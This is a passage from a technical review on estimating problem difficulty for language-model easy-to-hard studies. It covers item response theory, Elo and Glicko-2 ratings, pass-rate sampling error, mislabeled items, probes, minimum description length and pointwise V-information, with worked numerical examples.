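| 100 weaker models | 50 | not tested | 25 |
| 100 stronger models | not tested | 75 | 75 |
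| Pass rate | 50% | 75% | 50% |

B is the easiest problem by pass rate, and A and C are equally hard. But both groups attempted problem C, and the odds of solving it are 3 to 1 for the stronger models and 1 to 3 for the weaker ones, so the two groups are 2.20 logits apart in ability. If the weaker models' ability is 0, problem A has a difficulty of 0 and problem C has a difficulty of 1.10. The stronger models then have an ability of 2.20, and because their odds on B are also 3 to 1, B has the same difficulty as C. Problem A is therefore the easiest, and B had the highest pass rate only because no weaker model attempted it.

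### Discrimination and guessing

The Rasch model assumes that all problems separate strong solvers from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each problem a discrimination, *s*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*(*a* − *d*)))

If a problem's discrimination, *s*, is 2, a solver one logit above the problem's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a solver one logit below it succeeds 12% of the time. If *s* is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. Ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key can lower *s*, because strong solvers then do little better than weak ones.

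Discrimination varies in practice. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to eight benchmarks, counting safe responses as correct. Within each benchmark, the items' discriminations differed by a factor of about ten, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal discrimination on all eight.

When discrimination varies, the difficulty ranking depends on which solvers succeeded, so it can differ from the pass-rate ranking even if no answers are missing. A problem with a higher difficulty value can also be easier for weak solvers. Suppose one problem has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, and another has a difficulty of 1.5 and a discrimination of 0.5. A solver with an ability of 3 is more likely to solve the first (98% against 68%), but a solver with an ability of 0 is more likely to solve the second (32% against 12%).

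Multiple-choice questions need another adjustment because even a solver who knows nothing will sometimes be right. The three-parameter model adds a floor, *g*:

*p* = *g* + (1 − *g*) / (1 + exp(−*s*(*a* − *d*)))

Random guessing among four answer options gives a *g* of 0.25, so a solver whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time. Researchers can estimate *g* for each question or fix it in advance. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) fixes it at one divided by the number of options, and at zero for questions without options.

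More parameters don't always give better difficulty estimates. Kordi and colleagues also tried a four-parameter model, which adds a ceiling so that even the best solver can have less than a 100% chance of answering correctly. It placed questions that no solver had answered correctly near the middle of the difficulty scale, probably because a ceiling close to zero already explains the failures and the answers then provide almost no information about difficulty. Guessing parameters caused similar trouble. Some easy questions got high difficulty estimates because the model attributed correct answers to lucky guesses. Kordi and colleagues therefore chose the Rasch model.

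### Elo and Glicko-2

Chess sites rate puzzles with a method that looks different but rests on the same formula. A puzzle counts as a player who wins when the solver fails. In the Elo system, the solver's expected result, on a scale where success is 1 and failure is 0, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*puzzle rating* − *solver rating*) / 400))

After each attempt, the solver's rating changes by *K* × (result − *E*), where *K* is a constant that sets how quickly ratings move, and the puzzle's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. Suppose a solver rated 1500 attempts a puzzle rated 1700, and *K* is 20. The expected result, *E*, is 0.24. If the solver succeeds, the solver gains 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points, and the puzzle's rating drops to about 1685. If the solver fails, the solver loses only about 5 points and the puzzle gains the same amount, because failure was the more likely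 result.

An advantage of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, so 400 points equal 2.30 logits, and one logit is about 174 points. Apart from the unit, Elo's formula is the same as the Rasch model. But a Rasch fit treats each solver's ability as fixed and uses all the answers at once, while Elo updates ratings after each attempt, so it can track a solver who is improving.

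Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, says Elo's fundamental weakness is that it treats all ratings as equally precise. Glicko-2 gives each player a rating deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is, and a volatility, which measures how erratic the player's results are. The more uncertain a rating is, the further a result moves it. Suppose the same solver has a deviation of 50 and the same puzzle has a typical volatility of 0.06. If the puzzle is new and has a deviation of 350, one success by the solver lowers the puzzle's rating by about 305 points and its deviation to 266. If the puzzle has already been attempted many times and has a deviation of 50, its rating falls by only 11 points.

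### Easy2Hard-Bench

Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, used IRT and Glicko-2 to rate about 92,000 problems in six datasets.

| Dataset | Problems | Whose results | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests | 3,975 | students | IRT |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 7,663 | contestants | Glicko-2 |
| Lichess (chess puzzles) | 76,763 | players | Glicko-2 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | language models | IRT |
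| ARC | 1,172 | language models | IRT |
| WinoGrande (common-sense reasoning) | 1,267 | language models | IRT |

For the mathematics problems, which come from the AMC, the AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, Ding and colleagues used the percentage of participants who solved each problem. Percentages alone don't show whether one year's participants were stronger than another's, so they assumed that the students entering a given contest are equally able every year. They also used the contest ratings from Art of Problem Solving as a reference for putting different contests on a common scale, so their finding that the difficulties agree with those ratings is not an independent check. AMC students choose from a list of options, but the dataset leaves the options out, so a model faces a harder task on those problems than the students did.

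Ding and colleagues applied Glicko-2 to Codeforces contestants' attempts and rating histories. For chess, they kept the ratings that Lichess had already computed. The blog post *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2* objects that Lichess updates ratings after every game, whereas Glicko-2 processes all the games in a rating period together. Ding and colleagues kept only puzzles with a one-move answer, which avoids the mismatch between ratings and answers in Burns and colleagues' chess experiment.

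The other three datasets have no public record of human results, so Ding and colleagues used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a website that published the answers of thousands of language models to each question. A search program picked a subset of the models whose ranking of the questions by difficulty came as close as possible to human judgments.

To check these difficulty estimates, the researchers had 50 students compare 100 pairs of questions from each dataset, with five votes per pair. The majority agreed with the estimated order for 94% of the pairs from GSM8K, 74% from ARC and 73% from WinoGrande, where guessing would give 50%. These figures probably overstate the agreement, because the researchers had chosen the models to match human judgments and left out pairs with very similar difficulties. The students also didn't have to solve the questions, so the check compares the models' results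 with human opinions of difficulty rather than human performance.

### Ten bins from thousands of models

Kordi and colleagues used answers from the same leaderboard but did not try to match human judgments. Their main datasets are ARC, GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro, BBH (a collection of reasoning tasks) and MuSR (questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries). Each dataset has answers from 4,354 to 5,870 models. The leaderboard used only level 5 problems from MATH, so even the easiest MATH problems in this study are at the highest difficulty level for people.

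They fitted a separate Rasch model to each dataset with a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior (an assumption about which abilities and difficulties are plausible) and updates it using the answers. They then sorted the questions by estimated difficulty into their ten bins. As a check, they tested two Qwen3 models that had not contributed to the estimates. Both did worse as the bins got harder, so the ranking carries over to at least some newer models. They also looked for wrong answer keys among the hardest questions and found five in GSM8K's hardest bin, less than 4% of its questions.

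Kordi and colleagues prefer IRT to measures such as average accuracy because IRT takes the models' abilities into account. But if every model was tested on every question in a dataset, as is usual on a leaderboard, ranking the questions by pass rate would give the same order and therefore the same ten bins, apart from small fitting errors. Using the same prior for every question doesn't change this. The study's strength is probably its large number of models, and the Rasch model adds little.

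Kordi and colleagues found that the ranking barely changed when they repeated the fit with a random quarter, half or three quarters of the 4,354 models. The Spearman correlations with the full ranking were between 0.998 and 1.000. Even a quarter is more than 1,000 models, enough to estimate a pass rate to within a few percentage points if the models are independent.

However, the solvers are not independent. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists independence between solvers among the basic assumptions of IRT, but many models on a public leaderboard are modified versions of the same few base models. If a quarter of the models descend from one base model that has learned a false fact, that mistake can lower a question's pass rate by up to 25 percentage points. Random subsets can't reveal this because each contains about the same mix of model families. Leaving out one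 whole family at a time would be a better test.

### Problems that everyone or no one solves

Maximum likelihood can't give a finite difficulty to a problem that nobody solves. Suppose ten models with an ability of 0 all fail a problem. If its difficulty is 3, the probability of ten failures is 62%. At a difficulty of 5 it is 94%, and at 10 it is almost 100%. Every increase makes the failures more probable, so there is no best value. If everyone solves the problem, the estimate falls without limit instead. *Rasch Analysis of the Mathematics Self Concept Questionnaire* (2018) removes such items.

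A Bayesian method gives a finite estimate, but the prior largely determines it. If the prior is a normal distribution centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable difficulty after ten failures is about 1.6. With a standard deviation of 3, the same ten failures give about 3.3. And if all the models attempted all the problems, every unsolved problem gets the same difficulty, whether it is slightly or far beyond the best model. An easy-to-hard study that estimates difficulty from solvers that are too weak therefore can't rank the unsolved problems, which matter most to its results.

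Researchers can learn more from failed attempts if they score them on more than pass or fail. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, compares each AI agent's solution with a human reference solution. Its IRT model uses both the metrics on which the agent beats the reference and the margin between their final scores. Two tasks that every agent fails can then get different difficulty estimates, because the agents may come closer to the human score on one of them. This method works only for tasks that have a human reference solution and a way to score partial success.

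### One scale for different solvers

A difficulty estimate is specific to the population of solvers whose answers produced it. The Rasch model assumes that solvers differ only in ability, which implies that problems have the same order of difficulty for weak and strong solvers. If people solve the third-grade question about a rolling ball more often than the eighth-grade question about a dam, but language models solve it less often, no single pair of difficulties can fit both populations. Test designers call this differential item functioning, and it can also occur between two groups of people or two families of models.

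Models can also have different strengths. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that under both the Rasch and the two-parameter model, a language model with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of answering each question correctly. The paper's alternative also places language models and questions as points in a shared space and lets the distance between them affect the chance of success, so a question no longer has one difficulty that applies equally to all models.

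A single ability is still a reasonable approximation for many purposes. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.79 when the benchmarks were in the same category and 0.68 when they were in different categories.

### Linking one test to another

In the example with problems A, B and C, problem C is the only connection between the two groups of models. Without it, a researcher could raise the estimated abilities of all the stronger models and the estimated difficulty of problem B by two logits and fit the answers equally well. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that most answers can be missing as long as the remaining ones connect all solvers and problems in a single network. One of its examples is an education dataset of 393,656 learners and 10,000 questions, with answers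 for only 2.6% of the possible learner-question pairs.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), uses such connections to compare AI models that never took the same test. An old and a new model may have no benchmark in common, but a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them. The index uses the formula of the two-parameter model to predict an AI model's average score on a whole benchmark, so it estimates a difficulty for each benchmark, not each question. The study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. It excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks to keep the network well connected.

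The scale needs a zero and a unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its discrimination to 1. Epoch AI rescaled the public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model when new results arrive, an AI model's index value can shift even if its benchmark scores stay the same. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) limits such shifts by fitting ten well-connected "anchor" benchmarks first and holding them fixed, so that newer benchmarks with few results can't distort the scale.

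The index has the same trouble with very hard tests as the Rasch model has with unsolved problems. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks. Most scores on these were close to zero, where the curve is flat and a wide range of difficulties fits almost equally well.

Averages also hide the differences between questions that an easy-to-hard study needs. *Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to results on individual tasks from many benchmarks, and its ranking of AI models broadly agreed with Epoch AI's. Fitting individual problems on one scale could improve comparisons across datasets, such as the one by Hase and colleagues between third-grade questions from ARC and college questions from MMLU. If enough models had answered both sets of questions, the researchers could have expressed the difficulty gap in logits instead of school years. Kordi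 and colleagues' bins don't allow this because they fitted each dataset separately, so the hardest tenth of ARC and the hardest tenth of MMLU-Pro are on unconnected scales.

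## What do a model's own pass rate, loss and reasoning length show?

Few experimenters have answers from thousands of solvers. Many recent training studies instead estimate difficulty from a single model, usually the one to be trained. The researchers count how many of the model's several attempts at each problem succeed, or they use a simpler measure, such as the length of its reasoning.

| Measure | How to get it | Does it need a known answer? |
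|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Sample *k* answers and count the correct ones | Yes |
| Loss | Look up the probability the model gives the correct answer | Yes |
| Entropy | Measure how spread out the model's predictions are | No |
| Reasoning length | Count the tokens before the final answer | No |
| Probe | Predict difficulty from the model's internal activations | No, but training the probe takes problems of known difficulty |

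### How many attempts are enough?

A model's answers vary because it picks each token partly at random. Each problem therefore has a true success rate, *p*, which a handful of attempts can only estimate. The chance of exactly *s* successes in *k* attempts is

C(*k*, *s*) *p*ˢ (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ˢ

where C(*k*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* of the *k* attempts. If the model solves a problem half the time, the chance of two or fewer successes in eight attempts is (1 + 8 + 28)/256, or 14%. If it solves a problem 10% of the time, the chance of eight failures is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

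| Attempts | Problem solved 50% of the time: at most a quarter of attempts succeed | Problem solved 10% of the time: no attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 66% |
| 8 | 14% | 43% |
| 32 | 0.4% | 3% |
| 128 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Leaving gaps between the categories also helps keep problems out of the wrong group. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) used 32 attempts per problem and counted pass rates of 81% to 91% as easy, 41% to 59% as medium and 5% to 16% as hard. If the model's true pass rate on a problem is 50%, the problem has less than a one in 10,000 chance of being counted as hard.

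Even many failed attempts can't show that a problem is impossible for the model. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) defines hard problems as those with no success in 64 attempts, but a problem the model solves 1% of the time has a 53% chance of meeting that definition.

Difficulty also depends on what counts as success, as Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues note in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026). Pass@*k*, a common alternative to the pass rate, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A problem that a model solves on 1% of attempts is very hard on a single attempt, but the model has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128. Pass@*k* and the pass rate can move in opposite directions. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), training on hard problems improved pass@128, but continuing for longer lowered single-attempt accuracy because the model lost its ability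 to solve easy problems.

### Gains that appear without training

Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50% on each of 1,000 problems. After eight attempts at each, about 145 problems will have two or fewer successes. If the experimenter calls these the hard set, the recorded pass rate on this set will be about 22%. Eight new attempts at each problem would give about 50%, so the model would seem to have improved by 28 points without any training. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Experimenters can avoid it by using one set of attempts to choose the hard problems and a fresh set to measure the baseline.

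A baseline that is too low also moves the SGR toward 100%. If the true scores are 40% zero-shot, 50% after easy training and 70% after hard training, the SGR is 10/30, or 33%. If the zero-shot score is recorded as 20% instead, the SGR becomes 30/50, or 60%.

Regression to the mean could affect the results in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), in which Xi, Guo and colleagues trained models to act in five simulated environments. They split both training and test tasks into easy and hard by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score over eight runs. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, this model scored 17.4 on the hard tasks before training and 77.5 after training only on easy ones. If the 17.4 came from the same runs that defined the split, it is too low. But the 3B version, which wasn't used to define the split, improved from 10.6 to 75.3, so regression to the mean can't explain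 most of the gain. The SGR is 94% for the 7B model and 88% for the 3B model.

### Hard, mislabeled or just hard for this model

Even a perfectly measured pass rate doesn't show why a model fails. The problem may be hard, the answer key may be wrong, or the model may have an unusual weakness. A hard set made up of one model's failures contains all three kinds of problem.

Most of the problems that a model never solves can be mislabeled. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks from real software projects in which hidden tests decide whether a solution is correct. They used two families of AI systems to look for tests that would reject a valid solution, and counted a task only if the systems could write a reasonable alternative solution that its tests rejected. In a sample of 512 tasks, they found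 such tests in 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. One test relied on a private method that the task description never mentioned.

Zhang and colleagues also repaired some tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description. The model then solved these tasks in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts. Its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same when the researchers retested it, so the improvement was not regression to the mean. Tests can also be too lenient. At least a quarter of the solutions that passed were wrong, which makes some tasks look easier than they are.

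Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found the same pattern in ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. People had relabeled its 50,000 validation images, so Guo could check the original labels. Overall, 11.1% were wrong, compared with 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 image classifiers got wrong. Of those 1,892 images, another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were what someone collecting hard images would want, with a correct label and a single labeled object.

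Wrong answer keys become a bigger problem as models improve, because they cause a larger share of the failures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 problems have a wrong answer key and every model fails those 50. A model that also fails 10% of the other 950 has 145 failures, 34% of them due to wrong keys. If a better model fails only 2% of the other 950, wrong keys cause 72% of its 69 failures.

A model may also fail a problem because of the answer format. *Cog-DRIFT* reports that models solved more of the same mathematics problems when the researchers changed the format, although a format that narrows the options makes guessing easier.

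Defining hardness with one model and testing another, as Xi and colleagues did with their 3B model, removes regression to the mean and reduces the influence of one model's quirks. But problems with wrong labels still look hard, because every model fails on them. Related models may also share weaknesses.

An early version of this approach used models of several sizes. For language tasks without human difficulty ratings, Burns and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that, along with every larger model, predicted the label correctly. If the first, third and fourth of four models were right and the second was wrong, the problem's difficulty was the size of the third. They trained models on problems below various difficulty cutoffs, always with the same number of problems, and tested them on problems of all difficulties. Raising the cutoff generally improved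 accuracy, but smaller models got worse once the training problems were beyond their capacity.

In the study where small models imitate stronger ones, Li and colleagues sorted problems into those the stronger model solved in all four attempts and those it solved in none. Training on either group led to nearly the same final accuracy. The hard group must include many problems that the stronger model can sometimes solve, since a problem with a 30% success rate has a 24% chance of four failures. The small model also learns from the stronger model's token probabilities, not the answer key, so wrong keys would do little harm in training.

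### Training on what the model fails

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, had models attempt each GSM8K training problem five times, then trained one copy of each model on the 10% of problems with the lowest pass rates and another on the 10% with the highest. Training on the hardest 10% raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the GSM8K test set by 34.2 points, compared with 3.5 points for the easiest 10%.

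The likely reason is their training method, GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers the same problem several times, and GRPO makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them. For Qwen3-4B, 34% of training steps on the hard tenth had mixed results, compared with 4% on the easy tenth.

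Pikus and colleagues also report that the model improved on a much harder test, from 33.3% to 40.0%, only when it was trained on hard problems. But the test had 15 questions, so this is one more correct answer.

In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), by contrast, GRPO worked best on problems of medium difficulty and worst on hard ones, defined as those with no success in eight attempts. The results may be compatible, because Qwen3-4B could evidently solve many problems in the hardest tenth of GSM8K. The later study also found that some of the hard problems that harmed training most had mismatched questions and answers.

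The meaning of "easy" varies just as much. *POPE* (2026) called a problem easy if the model solved it in about 30% of 128 attempts, which is below the medium range in the programming study. Adding such problems to a training set of hard ones sped up early progress on the hard problems, but the model ended up solving fewer of them than after training on hard problems alone.

A pass rate also goes out of date as the model learns. *DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) checked several existing ways of estimating difficulty during training against the model's current failure rate. Two independent measurements of the current rate differed by about 17 percentage points, only because the number of attempts was small. The existing estimates were off by more than 25 points on average, and their errors began to grow after about 40 training steps.

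Re-testing every problem at every step would take a lot of compute, so DARE reuses old answers. It weights each answer by the current model's probability of writing it divided by the probability for the version that wrote it, with limits on extreme values. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the wrong answers divided by the total weight of all answers. For example, if one right and one wrong answer are saved, and the current model is twice as likely to write the right one and half as likely to write the wrong one, the estimate falls from 50% to 0.5/2.5, or 20%. The estimate's accuracy was comparable to that of measuring the current rate directly. But when Zhou and colleagues used the various estimates only to choose training problems, none raised final accuracy on MATH problems by more than 2.4 points over random selection.

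### Loss and confidence

The loss on a problem is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model gives the correct answer. If *q* is 80%, the loss is 0.22, and if *q* is 10%, it is 2.30. For a multiple-choice question, the experimenter can get the loss from a single run. Loss is less suitable for long solutions because it adds up over every token. A model that can solve a problem may still have a high loss on the reference solution because it would word its own differently. Minimum description length, a related measure, adds up a model's losses as its training set grows.

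Wrong labels also distort loss as a measure of difficulty, because a good model gives a wrong label a low probability, which makes the loss high. Guo ranked the ImageNet images by the classifiers' average confidence in the given label and selected the lowest-ranked ones, matching the number of images that all 66 classifiers had got wrong. Of the selected images, 58% had wrong labels.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, regardless of which is correct, so it doesn't require an answer key. But a model can be confident in a wrong answer, or certain of the answer and unsure how to word it. Zhou and colleagues found that both entropy and the model's own difficulty ratings overstated the difficulty of easy problems.

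### Does longer reasoning mean a harder problem?

Models generally write more on harder problems, and they often need to. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the best limit on reasoning length for MATH problems rose from about 1,000 tokens at level 1 to 7,500 at level 5. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on puzzles was lower when models wrote more, and attributed this mainly to harder puzzles requiring more tokens.

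Reasoning length also reflects how well a particular attempt is going. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared questions at the same difficulty level and found that shorter reasoning was often more accurate. Length may track difficulty for people more closely than difficulty for the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, wrote more on contest problems that students had found hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

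On very hard problems, reasoning can instead get shorter as difficulty increases. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), the average length of failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 101,700 tokens at the lowest of four difficulty levels to 73,900 at the highest. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it fell from 31,300 to 19,900. According to the paper, this happens because the models drop each line of reasoning sooner. In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, models also reasoned for less time near the puzzle size at which they began to fail. The large difference between Claude and Gemini also means that reasoning lengths can't be compared across models.

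The length of a model's reasoning may depend as much on how familiar a problem is as on how difficult it is. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a written record of how a standard search algorithm solved it. The number of operations the algorithm needed was an exact measure of difficulty. On new mazes of the same type, the length of the model's reasoning roughly followed this measure, but on some other types of maze the two were unrelated. The model also solved only five of 100 grids with no walls, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. A small model trained only on mazes may behave differently from a large language model, but the experiment shows that long reasoning can be a sign of an unfamiliar problem.

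*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) proposes measuring the shortest piece of reasoning enough for the model to answer correctly. This leaves out text the model writes after it could already have answered. But finding this shortest piece requires a known answer, and the measure is undefined for a problem the model never solves.

### Reading difficulty from activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A linear probe takes the activations at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, and calculates a weighted sum:

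predicted difficulty = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

The *h* values are the activations. Researchers choose the weights and the constant *b* to minimize the squared errors on problems of known difficulty, then test the probe on other problems.

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on the contest mathematics problems from Easy2Hard-Bench, whose difficulty ratings come from students. One set of probes predicted those ratings, and another predicted the model's own pass rate. For comparison, they also predicted both from only the words in the question. The table shows Spearman correlations between the predicted and true values.

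| Prediction | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students, from activations | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Difficulty for students, from words | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's own pass rate, from activations | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Model's own pass rate, from words | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The probes predicted difficulty for students much better than they predicted the model's own success. Much of the information about student difficulty is already in the problems' vocabulary, probably because contests for older students cover different topics. Noise may also partly explain the weaker results for the model's own pass rate, since the researchers had only five answers per problem from GPT-OSS, compared with 50 from Qwen. And if GPT-OSS solves most problems every time at high effort, its pass rate has little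 variation to predict. Even so, the probes for the model's own success predicted its failures better than the student ratings did.

Probes can also show whether a difficulty rating stays relevant as a model learns. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* trained new probes at each step of reinforcement learning. Probes for contest ratings based on students' performance stayed accurate or improved, while probes for GSM8K ratings based on other language models' performance lost up to half their accuracy in some layers. The paper concludes that human ratings are the more stable signal, but the two problem sets also differ in subject matter and range of difficulty.

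A trained probe can rate the difficulty of a problem that nobody has solved. But researchers can train it only on problems whose difficulty they could measure, so the accuracy of its ratings for much harder problems depends on how well the probe itself generalizes from easy to hard.

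## Can difficulty be defined as how hard an answer is to learn?

Several measures count a label as harder if a learner needs more data, training or information to predict it. For example, a model might need 20 training examples to learn to answer one question and 900 to learn to answer another. The second question would count as harder, even if the model's pass rates on the two were the same after training. These measures seem well suited to easy-to-hard studies, which are about learning, but their results depend on the learner, and wrong labels can look like the hardest problems.

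### Counting the bits

Minimum description length (MDL) is the number of bits needed to send the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the questions. If a model gives the correct label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is the model's loss measured in bits.

No general method can find the shortest possible message, so researchers estimate its length with an online code. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain it with two people. Alice has the questions and labels, and Bob has only the questions. They start with identical untrained models. Alice sends one label, both of them train their models on it, and she uses the improved model to encode the next label. The total length for *n* labels is

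*L* = Σᵢ −log₂ *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is a question, *y*ᵢ is its label and *p*ᵢ is the model trained on the first *i* − 1 examples. Suppose the model gives the correct answers to three successive four-option questions probabilities of 25%, 50% and 80%. The message takes 2 + 1 + 0.32 = 3.32 bits, compared with 6 bits if the model had learned nothing. The total is the area under a learning curve that plots the loss against the number of training examples.

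Voita and Titov show that this measure can capture a difference in difficulty that accuracy misses. They trained a small classifier to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's internal states. In a control task, each word had a random part of speech, so the classifier had to memorize the words one by one. With states from the lowest layer, the classifier was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on the real one (93.7%). But the control labels took about 302,000 bits to send and the real labels only 173,000, because the classifier could learn the real pattern from far fewer examples.

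Retraining after every label is too slow for large models, so researchers send labels in blocks. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, used nine blocks, starting with 64 labels, and retrained after each block. They tested whether answers to subquestions help a model on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining two Wikipedia paragraphs. These answers shortened the message mainly while the model was still fairly inaccurate. Earlier studies had tested only fully trained models, which partly explains why some concluded that subquestions made little difference.

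Code length also depends on the learner. For example, a higher learning rate can make early predictions worse but the final model better. Perez and colleagues reduced this dependence by training several kinds of model and encoding each block with whichever gave the shortest code. Alice has to tell Bob which model she used for each block, but with ten models and nine blocks this adds only about 27 bits.

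### From datasets to single problems

An easy-to-hard study needs a score for each problem, but the online code doesn't directly provide a fair one, because the number of bits a label takes depends on when it is sent. The same label might take 2 bits if Alice sends it first and 0.1 bits if she sends it last. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, consider MDL unsuitable for estimating difficulty for this reason.

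Hase and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring questions that the models never train on. They set aside 1,000 other questions and train models on 5, 20, 80, 340 and 900 of them. For each scored question, they record the probability each model gives to the correct answer and average it over the five training sizes. They do this for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Falcon, Mistral, Persimmon and the first version of Llama) and average the four results. These weaker models stand in for people who can't label hard problems, and Llama-2-70b stands in for the stronger model people want to train.

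The resulting score is an average confidence rather than a code length, and the two can rank questions differently. This happens, for example, when a model gives the correct answer to question A a probability of 0.6 at both of two training sizes, and the correct answer to question B probabilities of 0.99 and 0.3.

| | Probabilities | Average confidence | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.600 | 1.47 bits |
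| Question B | 0.99 and 0.3 | 0.645 | 1.75 bits |

Question B is easier by average confidence but harder by code length. Code length adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities, which grow very large as a probability approaches zero, so a single bad prediction can outweigh several good ones. A bad prediction has a limited effect on average confidence, because it can lower the average of n predictions by at most 1/n.

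The average also gives more weight to early learning than the length of Alice's code does. If she sent 900 labels and retrained at the same sizes, she would use the model trained on five examples to encode only the next 15 labels, and the model trained on 340 to encode the remaining 560. Hase and colleagues weight the two models equally.

Only ARC and GSM8K had enough questions to set 1,000 aside. As a version that works on smaller datasets, the researchers use the models' zero-shot confidence in the correct answer. This measure involves no learning, so it is closer to the loss of a fixed model than to MDL.

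They also leave MDL for GSM8K out of their comparison of difficulty measures. MDL is valid only with a reasonably good model of the data, and the small models' loss on GSM8K problems is extremely high. When a model gives almost no probability to any of the correct answers, differences in MDL between problems probably reflect how the answers are written more than how hard the problems are. This limits the use of MDL on problems far beyond the weaker models, where an easy-to-hard study most needs a measure of difficulty.

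### Information a model can use

Encrypting a question doesn't remove any information from it, since anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But a model that can't break the code will find the question much harder. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore measure difficulty by how much information a particular family of models, V, can use. They build on earlier work that defined V-usable information as

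*I*(X → Y) = *H*(Y) − *H*(Y | X)

Here *H*(Y) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that a model in the family can reach without seeing the questions, and *H*(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach when it sees them. The more usable information a dataset contains, the easier it is for that family.

For a single problem, they define pointwise V-information (PVI):

PVI = log₂ *g*′(*y* | *x*) − log₂ *g*(*y*)

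The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on questions and labels, which gives *g*′, and another on labels with the questions left blank, which gives *g*. If a test has four answer options that are correct equally often, *g* gives each a probability of 25%. If *g*′ gives the correct answer 90%, the question's PVI is −0.15 + 2 = 1.85 bits. At 25% the PVI is zero, and at 5% it is −2.32 bits, which means the model predicts the correct answer better without the question.

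In this example, PVI ranks the problems in the same order as the loss of *g*′ because the second term is always 2 bits. The rankings can differ when some labels are more common than others. If 70% of the sentences in a dataset are grammatical, and *g*′ gives the correct label a probability of 60% for one ungrammatical sentence and one grammatical sentence, the loss is the same for both. But the PVI is 1 bit for the ungrammatical sentence and −0.22 bits for the grammatical one, because only the prediction for the ungrammatical sentence is better than a guess based on how common the labels are.

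Ethayarajh and colleagues tested PVI mainly on SNLI, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. PVI scores from different models correlated at more than 0.80. On CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with less usable information, the correlations were only between 0.40 and 0.65. Annotators also agreed less on sentence pairs with lower PVI, so the measure is somewhat related to how hard people find the pairs.

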